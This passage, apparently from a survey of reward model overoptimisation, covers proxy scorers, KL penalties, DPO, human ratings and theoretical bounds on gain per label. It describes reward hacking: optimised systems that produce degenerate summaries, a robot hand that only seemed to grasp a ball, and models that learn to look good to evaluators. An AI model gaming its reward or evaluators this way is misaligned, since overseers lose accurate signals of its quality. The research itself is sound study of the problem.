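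More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them gained little. Repeated passes over the same labels helped much less than new labels. On the held-out comparisons, where guessing gives a loss of 0.693, one pass over 2,000 labels gave 0.686, four passes gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 labels gave 0.655. Larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer labels to do clearly better than chance, although other results inside OpenAI conflicted with this. The coefficients followed no clean trend with the number of labels. Aouad and colleagues have since tried to describe the relationship with a law in which the peak gain grows as the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels.

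The size of the language model made surprisingly little difference. The 6-billion-parameter model started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less, as expected given that it had less room to improve. But both peaked at almost the same divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold score, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The KL penalty worked like stopping early. Runs with different penalties had about the same gold score at the same divergence, and a stronger penalty only made the run settle sooner. Penalised runs had a higher proxy score at a given divergence, so a developer watching only that score would have credited the penalty with an improvement that the gold score did not show. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*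 (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reran the set-up with open models, a 7-billion-parameter simulated rater and a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. With a single proxy of 44 million parameters, a penalty coefficient of 0.2 prevented overoptimisation but also lowered the gold score considerably, as one would expect if the penalty mainly stops optimisation early.

Reinforcement learning's divergence grows so much faster than best-of-n's because each training step starts from the result of the one before. Without a penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score for the same gold gain, but it reached a higher peak gold score. The methods may differ more sharply for scores with heavy tails. *Tail-Aware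 Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of such scores, best-of-n can raise the average score no faster than a power of $\log n$. This bound rules out the worst of the runaway scores that Kwa and colleagues showed to be possible under a KL penalty.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that direct preference optimisation (DPO) is also prone to overoptimisation, even though it never uses a scorer to grade new outputs. They trained models from the open Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, on the Reddit summary comparisons at seven strengths of the KL constraint. They also tested two variants of DPO that differ only in the loss function: IPO, which targets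 a fixed margin between the chosen and the rejected output, and SLiC, which stops widening the margin once it is large enough. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with the ones in the dataset.

For all three methods, the win rate rose with divergence and then fell. Under a loose constraint, the models did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost at once, while the largest held up better, and under IPO it declined little or not at all. In DPO the language model and the implicit reward model are the same network, so enlarging one enlarges the other, and these results do not necessarily conflict with the weak effect of model size found in 2022.

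The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the divergence. However, a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well as that formula. The later data therefore support a hump but don't determine its exact form.

This happens because the DPO loss does not determine how much probability the model gives to answers outside the comparison data. Take a prompt with three possible answers, A, B and C, and a base model that makes A and B equally likely. One rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared C with anything. The loss is lowest whenever the trained model also makes A and B equally likely. A model that gives each of them 50% therefore minimises the loss, but so does one that gives each 0.05% and C the remaining 99.9%. Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small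 network on a toy problem with a single comparison between two sequences, and all three methods moved probability to sequences outside the data.

Length was part of the problem in the summary experiment, especially for the smallest model, whose implicit rewards followed length most closely. But correcting for length did not remove the decline. Among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy on the comparisons had no visible relation to the win rate, so it did not help to pick a good model.

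### Newer models as judges

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) applied the method to trained LLM judges and creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their simulated rater was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories in which the story with more upvotes counted as better. They used it to relabel other story pairs, then trained smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. In each round of optimisation, a language model wrote two new stories per prompt, the judge chose between them, and a DPO step trained the language model on those choices.

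When the reasoning judge and the language model each had 4 billion parameters, the gold rating again rose and then fell. Between training steps 320 and 460, the system's rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. These are Elo ratings, a rescaled Bradley–Terry score on which a 400-point difference corresponds to odds of ten to one, so the simulated rater should prefer the stories from step 320 to those from step 460 about 85% of the time. The exact size of the fall is unreliable because each setting had only one training run, and the gold rating was 577 just ten steps before the end.

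A larger proxy again helped. Replacing a 4-billion-parameter verdict-only judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the same 4-billion-parameter language model's peak gold rating from 1,488 to 1,719, so using a judge larger than the model it trains can be worthwhile. The gain from size was less regular for reasoning judges, and the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

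The newer results on language model size seem to conflict with those from 2022. When trained against the same reasoning judge, models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of the run, the 4-billion model around step 320 and the 8-billion model around step 130. Raychev and colleagues counted steps, while the earlier experiment compared divergences, so larger models may simply move faster along a similar curve.

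The 2026 experiment casts doubt on a 2022 conjecture by Gao and colleagues, who suspected, on weak evidence, that two proxies with the same loss on held-back comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation. Reasoning judges agreed with the simulated rater on fixed story pairs more often than verdict-only judges of the same size did, but training against the verdict-only judges led to higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched settings. Even within one judge's training, a checkpoint with 79.2% agreement gave better results when used for training than a later one with 82.3%.

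### Errors a simulated rater cannot reveal

A simulated rater stands in for people, and a proxy trained on its judgements learns its mistakes as if they were correct. Suppose people would give an answer 5 points, the simulated rater adds 2 because the answer is long, and the proxy copies that bonus and adds 1 more. The gold score is then 7 and the proxy score 8, so the experiment records an overestimate of 1 point when the true one is 3. If an optimiser lengthens the answers further, the gold score may rise while human ratings fall. Such shared errors make the measured curve look better than the real one. Gao and colleagues give the correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer, and both of their models came from the GPT-3 family. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about training on AI feedback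 in general, where the scorer learns the supervising model's blind spots.

The measured fall can also be too steep. The simulated rater was also trained on ordinary outputs, so it may misjudge the strange ones that optimisation produces. In the riddle, it gave "A sponge" 0.48 but gave 0.55 to the winner of 30,000 drafts, an answer about potholes that damage passing vehicles. The rater in the writing experiment agreed with Reddit's votes on 79% of held-back story pairs, but people wrote all of those stories, so the figure may not hold for stories from an optimised model.

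Raychev and colleagues checked part of their result with a second judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. It compared 80 pairs of stories from systems trained by verdict-only and reasoning judges, and preferred the verdict-only side in 42, too close to half to confirm the advantage. Their simulated rater was a verdict-only model, so it may have favoured systems trained by judges with similar biases. In one of these settings, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only system at its peak began with the same line. A person reading a dozen stories would notice this repetition, but it cannot be detected by a rater that compares one pair at a time.

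Adding artificial noise to a simulated rater's labels does not make them equivalent to human labels. Human raters typically agree with one another 60% to 75% of the time, so Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of their simulated labels. Aouad and colleagues made mistakes more likely between answers of similar quality, which changed about a third of their labels. Random mistakes like these average out as labels accumulate. But if most human raters favour confident wording, the proxy learns that bias more accurately as it is trained on more of their labels.

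People can also choose an output that only looks like what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. They left this source of overoptimisation out of their experiment. A simulated rater trained on those people's choices would have given the trick a high gold score.

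## What people said as optimisation went on

Human ratings can expose errors that a simulated rater would share with its proxy. Some experimenters had people rate a system once before optimisation and once after, while others had people rate a series of systems, each optimised harder than the last. Only a series can show a peak in the ratings, because a system that ends up better than it started may have been better still halfway through.

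### Training on word overlap

Before reward models became common, developers optimised against fixed formulas. BLEU, long the standard score for machine translation, counts the words and short phrases that a translation shares with a human one. ROUGE does much the same for summaries. These formulas aren't fitted to human ratings, so they are crude proxies for them.

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, first trained English-to-French models to imitate human translations, then refined them by reinforcement learning on a sentence-level form of BLEU until the score on a development set barely changed. Raters fluent in both languages compared four translations of each of 500 sentences side by side and graded them from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). Both neural systems in the comparison combined eight models.

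| Translation | BLEU | Average human grade |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

Reinforcement learning raised BLEU by 0.81 points, but the human grade did not move. Wu and colleagues offered three possible reasons: the sample was small, the BLEU gain was small, and BLEU may not match quality as people perceive it. In the first two rows of the table, moving from the phrase-based system to the neural one added 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 to the grade, or about 0.18 per BLEU point. At that rate, reinforcement learning should have added 0.14 to the grade. If grades vary by about a point from sentence to sentence, the standard error on the difference between two systems is roughly 0.06, so a gain of 0.14 would probably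 have been visible. The system had not reached a ceiling either, since human translators scored 0.38 higher. Most likely, the grade plateaued because the last BLEU points came from matching the reference's wording in ways that raters did not care about.

Training on ROUGE lowered human ratings in one study. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model to summarise CNN and Daily Mail news articles, then continued training it with reinforcement learning. At each step, the model wrote one summary by random sampling and another by always taking the most probable next word. If the sampled summary had the higher ROUGE-L score (a version of ROUGE based on the longest sequence of words shared with the reference), training made it more probable. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then graded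 summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance. Five people graded each summary without knowing which system had produced it.

| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human summaries | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Imitation and ROUGE-L together | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |
| ROUGE-L alone | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |

The system with the best ROUGE score wrote by far the least readable summaries, which often trailed off into fragments. One, about the racing driver Jenson Button, contained the pieces "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and ended with a string of isolated words and full stops. It still scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words, while the imitation model's summary of the same article scored 41.6. ROUGE counts a matching word wherever it appears, so a fragment can score as highly as a sentence. When the experimenters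 tried ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of words, as the reward, the model instead wrote up to the maximum length almost every time and often broke off mid-sentence.

The middle row comes from a mixed objective, which also rewarded the model for giving high probability to the words of human summaries. This model kept only about 40% of the gain in ROUGE-L but got the best grades on both scales. If the three rows represent no, moderate and full pressure to raise ROUGE, readability rises a little and then falls sharply. That comparison is only approximate, because the mixed objective added a second goal as well as reducing the pressure on ROUGE.

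*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) suggests that a system trained on ROUGE alone may lose what it had learned about language from imitation. The paper replaced ROUGE with rewards based on question answering, which test whether a summary contains the answers to questions about the text. Human raters found the resulting summaries significantly more relevant. Readability still depended on how the component scores were combined, and equal weights gave significantly less readable summaries than learned weights.

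### Scorers fitted to people's choices

Ziegler and colleagues compared two proxies on a simple task, in which a language model had to continue a passage from a book in a positive tone. One proxy was a classifier trained to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews, and the other was a reward model fitted to 5,000 human choices among continuations. After reinforcement learning against each, labelers preferred the system trained on human choices to the one trained on the classifier 77% of the time, and to the original model 88% of the time. A similar system trained to write vivid physical descriptions won 86% of its comparisons with the original model. Quadrupling the number of labels made no clear difference, as the 5,000-label systems won 48% and 47% of comparisons against their 20,000-label counterparts.

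For the harder task of summarising Reddit posts, Ziegler and colleagues compared a reward model fitted only to the base model's outputs with one retrained 19 times during optimisation, using fresh labels for the system's latest outputs. Labelers preferred the summaries produced with the retrained model 71% of the time, and the model that wasn't retrained often led to inaccurate summaries. Fresh labels had brought no such advantage on the two style tasks, probably because those simpler tasks left less room for the reward model to go wrong as the outputs changed.

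The experiment also produced high ratings that the researchers distrusted. The summarisers mostly copied whole sentences from the text, and labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the labelers only 46% of the time (guessing would give 25%). The researchers suspected that some labelers looked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy. They warned that when the same group of people is used to train and evaluate a model, good ratings show only that the model has learned to satisfy that group.

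### A curve drawn by trained labelers

Stiennon and colleagues designed their labelling procedure around this problem. They first compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements, then wrote instructions. During paid training, new labellers learned which summary the researchers had chosen in some comparisons and why. Only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough could continue. Before reading the post, a labeller wrote down what each of the two summaries seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post might miss. The labeller then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were.

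Supervision continued throughout the project. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement. The researchers also answered labelers' questions in a chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers. On pairs of summaries from a small supervised model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73%. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% on a subset of the training data, but the team usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs.

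To see what happens under stronger optimisation, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a range of systems against an earlier reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, each with a different KL penalty. Labelers compared each system's summaries with those written by the original posters. The researchers also used the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the reward model's scores into predicted win rates for the same comparisons.

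At first the actual win rate rose along with the predicted one. Under stronger optimisation it fell behind the prediction and then declined, until the reward model was anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences. If the reward model had only stopped providing useful information, the win rate would have levelled off instead of falling.

Among three of the systems trained against this reward model, those with a smaller penalty ended further from the starting model. The distance was 3.8 nats with a coefficient of 0.10, 9.4 nats with 0.07, and 19 nats with 0.05, so halving the penalty increased the divergence fivefold. The smaller of the project's two final systems, trained with a coefficient of 0.05 against a later reward model, ended at 18 nats and still beat the human-written summaries.

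### Summaries at 250 nats

One system in the series had moved 250 nats from the original system. The target length was at most 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), so that is at least 5 nats per token. On average, each token was well over a hundred times more probable under the optimised system than under the original. Best-of-n would need about $e^{251}$ drafts to move that far, which is impossible in practice.

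Stiennon and colleagues published samples from this system. One poster had written that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The system produced a long, misspelt and abusive complaint about a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby. The subject was still recognisable, but summaries of eight unrelated posts, including one about a broken fridge and another about a flatmate's rent, all contained three question marks followed by the words "negatively effecting". Most ended with a plea such as "pls halp".

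Random errors in the score are unlikely to have produced the same phrases for every post. The reward model evidently overrated certain features regardless of the subject, and optimisation made them more common. Tests of a later reward model of the same size, the final 1.3-billion-parameter version, suggest two such features.

To test whether the reward model favoured requests for advice, the testers took summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for help, and added "What should I do?" to each. The reward model scored the version with the question higher 66% of the time. About two thirds of the posts in the whole dataset concern relationships, and many of them do ask for advice, so such a question must often have been a sign of a good summary.

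The other possible explanation is length. Labelers had edited summaries to improve them. When an edit made the summary longer, the reward model scored the edited version higher 87% of the time, and a second group of human judges preferred it 89% of the time. When an edit made the summary shorter, the figures were 64% for the reward model and 76% for the judges.

A larger reward model still had some of these faults. The 6.7-billion-parameter version preferred the original summary to the one with the added question 75% of the time. But it preferred a post's title to the same title written twice only 58% of the time, compared with 85% for the smaller model. Neither fault would have done much harm on ordinary pairs of summaries, since few summaries contain word-for-word repetition.

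### Reward models against ROUGE

The same project used best-of-n to compare proxies. The experimenters drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from a supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters and selected the best according to each of four scorers: ROUGE, the two final reward models, and an earlier reward model trained on about three quarters as many labels. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the different scales of ROUGE and the reward models do not affect the comparison. The largest n corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.6 nats from the supervised model.

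Human preference for summaries selected by ROUGE peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, than for those selected by any reward model. It also seemed to fall much faster afterwards. This happened even though ROUGE compares each draft with the human-written summary of the same post, which no deployed scorer would have. Stiennon and colleagues also found that their final systems had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised ones, even though people clearly preferred them, so a developer relying on ROUGE alone would have concluded that training had made the summaries slightly worse.

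People preferred the optimised summaries partly because they were longer. The final systems wrote longer summaries than the original posters did, and longer summaries can cover more of a post. After a statistical correction for length, preference for the optimised summaries fell by about 5 percentage points, leaving the larger system at around 65%. Length accounted for about a third of that system's lead over the supervised model of the same size. On the seven-point scale, labelers gave the optimised system's summaries the top overall grade 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model and 23% for the human-written summaries.

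Moderate optimisation also improved human ratings on news articles, which the reward model had not been trained on. The larger system's news summaries received an average grade of 5.25, against 4.41 for a supervised model that had also been trained only on Reddit summaries. However, the news test covered only one strength of optimisation, so it cannot show whether ratings would peak earlier on news than on Reddit.

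### Crowdworkers and general instructions

The second human curve concerns a broader task and less closely supervised raters. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, started from LLaMA 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on 10,000 examples of instructions and answers. They then collected human choices between pairs of its answers to another 10,000 instructions and fitted a reward model to them. The raters were 16 Mechanical Turk workers, selected from 34 by a test of 25 questions on which most of the researchers had agreed. (The team later dropped one whose choices matched GPT-4's only half the time.)

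For evaluation, workers compared each system's answers to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time, so each win rate had a standard error of just under 2 percentage points.

| System | Human win rate against Davinci003 |
|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the preferred answers | 37.9% |
| Fine-tuned on best-of-n outputs | 45.7% |
| Best-of-n | 50.7% |
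| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 55.1% |

These are the results at favourable settings. With more PPO steps or more drafts, the human win rate rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. PPO's win rate peaked after 40 to 80 steps of a 390-step run, so most of the planned training would have been wasted or harmful. The best number of drafts was around 16. The paper labels the best-of-n figure as best-of-1,024 in one table and gives 51% for best-of-16 in another. These may well be the same measurement, so they aren't evidence of a plateau between 16 and 1,024 drafts.

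Here too, length explains some of the improvement. Workers preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time, and answers with lists 69% of the time. Before optimisation, answers averaged 278 characters. The averages afterwards followed a different course under each method:

| Method | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 479 (4 drafts) | 565 (16 drafts) | 680 (128 drafts) |
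| PPO | 683 (40 steps) | 624 (80 steps) | 496 (200 steps) |

Under best-of-n, answers kept getting longer after the win rate had peaked. Raters generally liked longer answers, so something else must have outweighed the benefit of length. Under PPO, answers became shorter again as ratings fell, and the shorter length could explain part of that decline. Dubois and colleagues also noticed that the longer answers still contained invented facts, and they were unsure whether optimisation had improved accuracy. Win rate can therefore rise largely because of changes in style.

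### Which simulated raters reproduced the fall

Dubois and colleagues collected the human curve partly to check their simulated raters against it. They built 13 such raters from three OpenAI models with varied prompts. To imitate the inconsistency of real people, they drew a rater at random for each comparison and flipped a quarter of the labels. They compared this noisy pool with a single GPT-4 prompt that always gave the same answer to the same question.

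In the table, inconsistency is the share of judgements that differed from the majority of three others from the same source. The last column shows whether the win rate, as measured by people or the corresponding simulated rater, eventually fell.

| Source of the training labels | Inconsistency | Fall under strong optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 35% | Yes |
| 13 raters with flipped labels | 43% | Yes |
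| 13 raters without flipped labels | 26% | No |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 10% | No |

Flipping labels mattered most. It also seemed to make the win rate fall with the single GPT-4 prompt, though less than in the full pool. The experimenters tried flipping 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels, and 25% was the smallest share that made the win rate fall.

Randomly flipped labels can cause a decline, whereas independent noise in the score only slows progress. The reward model learns from a limited set of labels, and some of the flips will by chance favour a particular style or turn of phrase. After training, this becomes a fixed error that applies to every output with the same feature, and an optimiser can exploit it. Flipping a quarter of the labels halves the average difference between the votes for the better and the worse output, so a developer needs roughly four times as many labels to measure that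 difference equally well. With 35% flipped, the factor is about 11. More labels should therefore postpone this kind of decline.

A simulated rater's agreement with people poorly predicted whether it would reproduce the curve. The pool without flips matched the majority of three human judgements 65% of the time, about as often as another human did (66%), and the best single GPT-4 prompt matched it 68% of the time. But experiments with the consistent GPT-4 rater gave the false impression that optimisation could safely continue. They also made best-of-1,024 look much better than PPO, although people rated PPO higher.

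GPT-4 supplied both the training labels and the evaluation, so the steady rise under GPT-4 does not show that human ratings rose. Crowdworkers judged one such system after 30 PPO steps, and its win rate was 50%, up from 44% before optimisation. They did not judge later steps, so their ratings could have fallen after that.

The gap was starker with the noisy pool. PPO raised the win rate measured by simulated raters from 37% to 47%, but crowdworkers gave the best PPO system trained on these labels 43%, no better than the model before optimisation. Training on human labels had brought the figure to 55%. The simulated raters still ranked the full set of systems much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98, provided that each method was trained separately on each kind of label. Simulated raters can therefore be useful for choosing a method even if their labels are poor for training the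 system that people will use.

### Why small declines are hard to see

The human evaluations in *AlpacaFarm* cost $242 per system, or about 30 cents per comparison. With 805 comparisons for each of two checkpoints, the difference between their win rates has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a fall would have to be around 5 points to stand out clearly. That is almost half of what PPO gained over the starting model. Detecting a 2-point fall with the same confidence would take about 5,000 comparisons per checkpoint and cost about $1,500 per checkpoint. A trend across many checkpoints is easier to establish than a difference between two, but each extra checkpoint costs more money to evaluate.

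This cost makes simulated raters attractive, and the 2024 and 2026 curves described earlier relied on them. The two curves based on human ratings date from 2020 and 2023. They used systems with 1.3 billion and 7 billion parameters, which are far less capable than current ones, so their exact peaks are a poor guide to how many steps or drafts a current system can take before human ratings start to fall.

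The signs of decline may also have changed. In a survey of work up to 2026, Wang and colleagues observe that over-optimised large models seldom collapse outright and more often learn to look good to whoever evaluates them. Any reader would have noticed the fault in the summaries at 250 nats, but a rater who spends a minute on each pair, the time the *AlpacaFarm* instructions allowed for, may miss an invented fact in the fourth paragraph of a confident answer.

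## How the faithfulness of the scorer limits the gain

A scorer's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces human preference, including on unfamiliar outputs, and several problems reduce it. If raters overlook invented facts, a scorer fitted to their choices will not penalise those facts. Even careful raters convey only part of what people prefer, because they disagree with one another and a developer can pay for only so many labels. The scorer's model may also be too simple to represent people's preferences, and optimisation soon produces outputs unlike those the raters compared.

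### Disagreement among raters

If 77% of people prefer summary A to summary B, two people picked at random will make the same choice with probability 0.77² + 0.23², or 65%. A scorer that always chooses A agrees with a random person 77% of the time, and no scorer can do better on this pair. Disagreement among raters therefore limits a scorer's measured accuracy, but that limit can be well above the rate at which raters agree with one another.

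Real test sets mix clear pairs with close ones. Raters would also agree 65% of the time if they were unanimous on 30% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, and then the best possible accuracy would be only 65%. In general, if two raters agree with average probability $a$, the best possible accuracy lies between $a$ and

$$\frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained small classifiers to predict human choices from the internal activations of 50 LLM judges. On MT-bench the classifiers matched the human label 75.6% of the time on average, although human raters agreed with one another only 64.6% of the time. If the raters are interchangeable, the formula gives a maximum accuracy of 77.0% for $a = 0.646$, so the result does not necessarily mean that the classifiers judge quality better than people do.

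A scorer can learn what most people prefer even when its measured accuracy has a low ceiling. If 60% of people prefer output A to output B, a single rater will choose B 40% of the time. The majority of nine raters will choose A 73% of the time, and the majority of 101 raters will do so 98% of the time. A reward model gets much the same benefit even if each pair is rated only once, because many different pairs share features such as length or tone. With enough labels, it could pick the more popular output in every pair, but its accuracy measured against individual labels would still be 60% on pairs with a 60/40 split.

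Averaging works for grades too. If the grades of any two raters have correlation $r$, the average of $k$ raters has a reliability of

$$\frac{k r}{1 + (k-1) r}$$

where reliability is the share of the variation in average grades that reflects real differences between outputs. With a correlation of only 0.3, nine raters reach 0.79. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people grade 300 answers from 0 to 100. Their grades had an average correlation of 0.967, for which the formula gives 0.996, the figure he reports. Such close agreement is unusual. The answers came from a language model with only 124 million parameters, so many of them may have been plainly bad.

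The two small LLM judges in the same study graded every answer three times. Each gave the same grade all three times for more than 90% of the answers, and averaging cannot remove an error that a judge makes every time. The judges' average grades had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the human averages.

Some disagreement among people is plain inconsistency. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that people shown pairs of answers in both orders gave conflicting verdicts on up to 33% of the pairs for complex tasks. Other disagreement reflects taste. If 60% of people like short answers and 40% like long ones, more labels will only give a more precise estimate of that split. A system optimised for the average will then write short answers and disappoint the other 40% on length.

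### How much gain a number of labels can support

Aouad and colleagues found that when a system may move at most $K$ nats from its base model, the largest improvement possible with $M$ comparisons grows as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, up to constants.

They derived this from a simplified model. There is a large pool of possible responses, and the quality of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$. Raters compare $M$ pairs, which the developer picks without knowing anything about quality, and the base model also responds without regard to quality. Then no way of using the labels can raise average quality by more than

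$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The limit from $K$ is the inequality that explains the early part of the 2022 curve. The limit from $M$ starts from the fact that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which at most $2pM$ on average suit the prompt. The labels carry no information about the rest, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The gain therefore cannot exceed the average of $Z$, the amount by which the best suitable response that raters compared exceeds average quality (or zero if none does). For any positive $t$,

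$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]} \le \mathbb{E}\left[e^{tZ}\right] \le 1 + 2pM\, e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \le (1 + 2pM)\, e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second replaces the largest of the exponentials with the sum of them all. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \frac{\log(1 + 2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

and the best choice of $t$ turns the right-hand side into $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

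A number of labels and a divergence can appear in the same formula because the divergence affects how many of the labelled outputs a system could still produce. A system that produces only a fraction $e^{-K}$ of the base model's outputs, in their original proportions, is $K$ nats away from it. Of the $2M$ outputs in $M$ comparisons, this system could still produce about $2Me^{-K}$. With 300,000 comparisons, that number falls below one at 13.3 nats, and past that point the labels provide almost no information about the system's outputs.

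The other half of the proof shows how to come close to the limit. The developer takes $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and has raters compare every pair, so 5,000 labels are enough to rank 100 responses. For each prompt, the system draws about $e^K$ of the suitable ranked responses at random, or uses all of them if there are fewer, and returns the highest-ranked one. This is best-of-n with a ranking in place of a score, and it stays within $K$ nats. Its gain is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$ when both terms in the minimum are large. Since the logarithm of $\sqrt{2M}$ is half that of $2M$, this falls short of the upper limit by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{2}$. If the labels are noisy as the Bradley–Terry model describes, the developer can rank responses by the share of comparisons they win, and the loss from ranking errors disappears as the number of labels grows.

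### The test of the law

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a simulated rater of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 separate pairs per prompt. The researchers trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then selected among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold gain each proxy reached. They repeated the test by reweighting the responses to imitate ideal reinforcement learning under a KL penalty, but did not train a language model against the proxies.

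The peak gain grows very slowly with the number of labels, $M$. For the smallest proxy with best-of-n, a curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, while curves in $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$ explained only 80.3% and 57.1%. Across all proxy sizes, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation with clean labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones.

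It is less certain whether they grow as $\sqrt{\log M}$ or as $\log M$. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, a statistical test did not distinguish the two forms, and $\log M$ fitted slightly better with noisy labels. For both larger proxies, the test favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were clean. The two forms are hard to separate because, between 600 and 300,000 labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ differs from a straight line in $\log M$ by at most about 4% of its total rise.

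If the bound were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, a 500-fold increase in labels, from 600 to 300,000, would multiply it by $\sqrt{12.6/6.4} \approx 1.40$. Going from 300,000 labels to 600,000 would raise the bound by a further 2.7%, and doubling it from its value at 300,000 would take about $8 \times 10^{21}$ labels.

The measured gain may not have risen by 40%, because the fitted curve also has an intercept. With a hypothetical intercept of −2 and a slope of 1, the gain would almost triple, from 0.53 to 1.55. The theoretical bound is not purely proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$ either. If only one response in a hundred suits a given prompt, 500 times as many labels raise the bound by 84%.

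Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the experiment also added prompts as it added labels, from 2 prompts in the smallest label set to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the improvement may have come from the variety of prompts, and a developer who collects more labels on the same prompts might gain less. The experiment also used a simulated rater, so it does not show how the law would look with human labels, whose errors are not all random.

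### Why a score of expected quality leads to a plateau

The proof uses a special proxy score, the expected quality of each response given all the labels. Write $s(y)$ for this score and $G(y)$ for true quality. For every way of choosing a response $y$ from the prompt and the labels,

$$\mathbb{E}[G(y)] = \mathbb{E}[s(y)]$$

because $s(y)$ is by definition the average of $G(y)$ over everything that the labels leave open. If stronger optimisation raises the average score by one point, it therefore also raises expected quality by one point. Once the system always returns the response with the highest $s$, both stop rising. Human ratings would reach a plateau and, apart from bad luck in a particular case, never fall.

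Such a scorer treats unfamiliar outputs differently than an ordinary reward model does. Suppose the labels show that one kind of prose answer is on average 1 point better than a typical answer, and nobody has compared any answers in verse. If the labels on prose have no bearing on verse, the expected quality of a verse answer is the average, 0. The scorer therefore gives verse a 0, and the optimiser will not switch to it because the prose answer scores higher. An ordinary reward model extrapolates from the prose and may give verse a 3, in which case the optimiser will produce verse whether or not people like it.

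Ordinary training finds a single set of parameters that fits the labels well. Computing expected quality requires correct prior probabilities for every pattern that human preferences might follow, then averaging over all the patterns that fit the labels. Nobody can do this exactly for a large neural network, so Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the divergence grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of labels, about 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase. Going further would be useless with their ideal score, but it may make the outputs worse with an ordinary reward model.

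### Limited capacity and unfamiliar outputs

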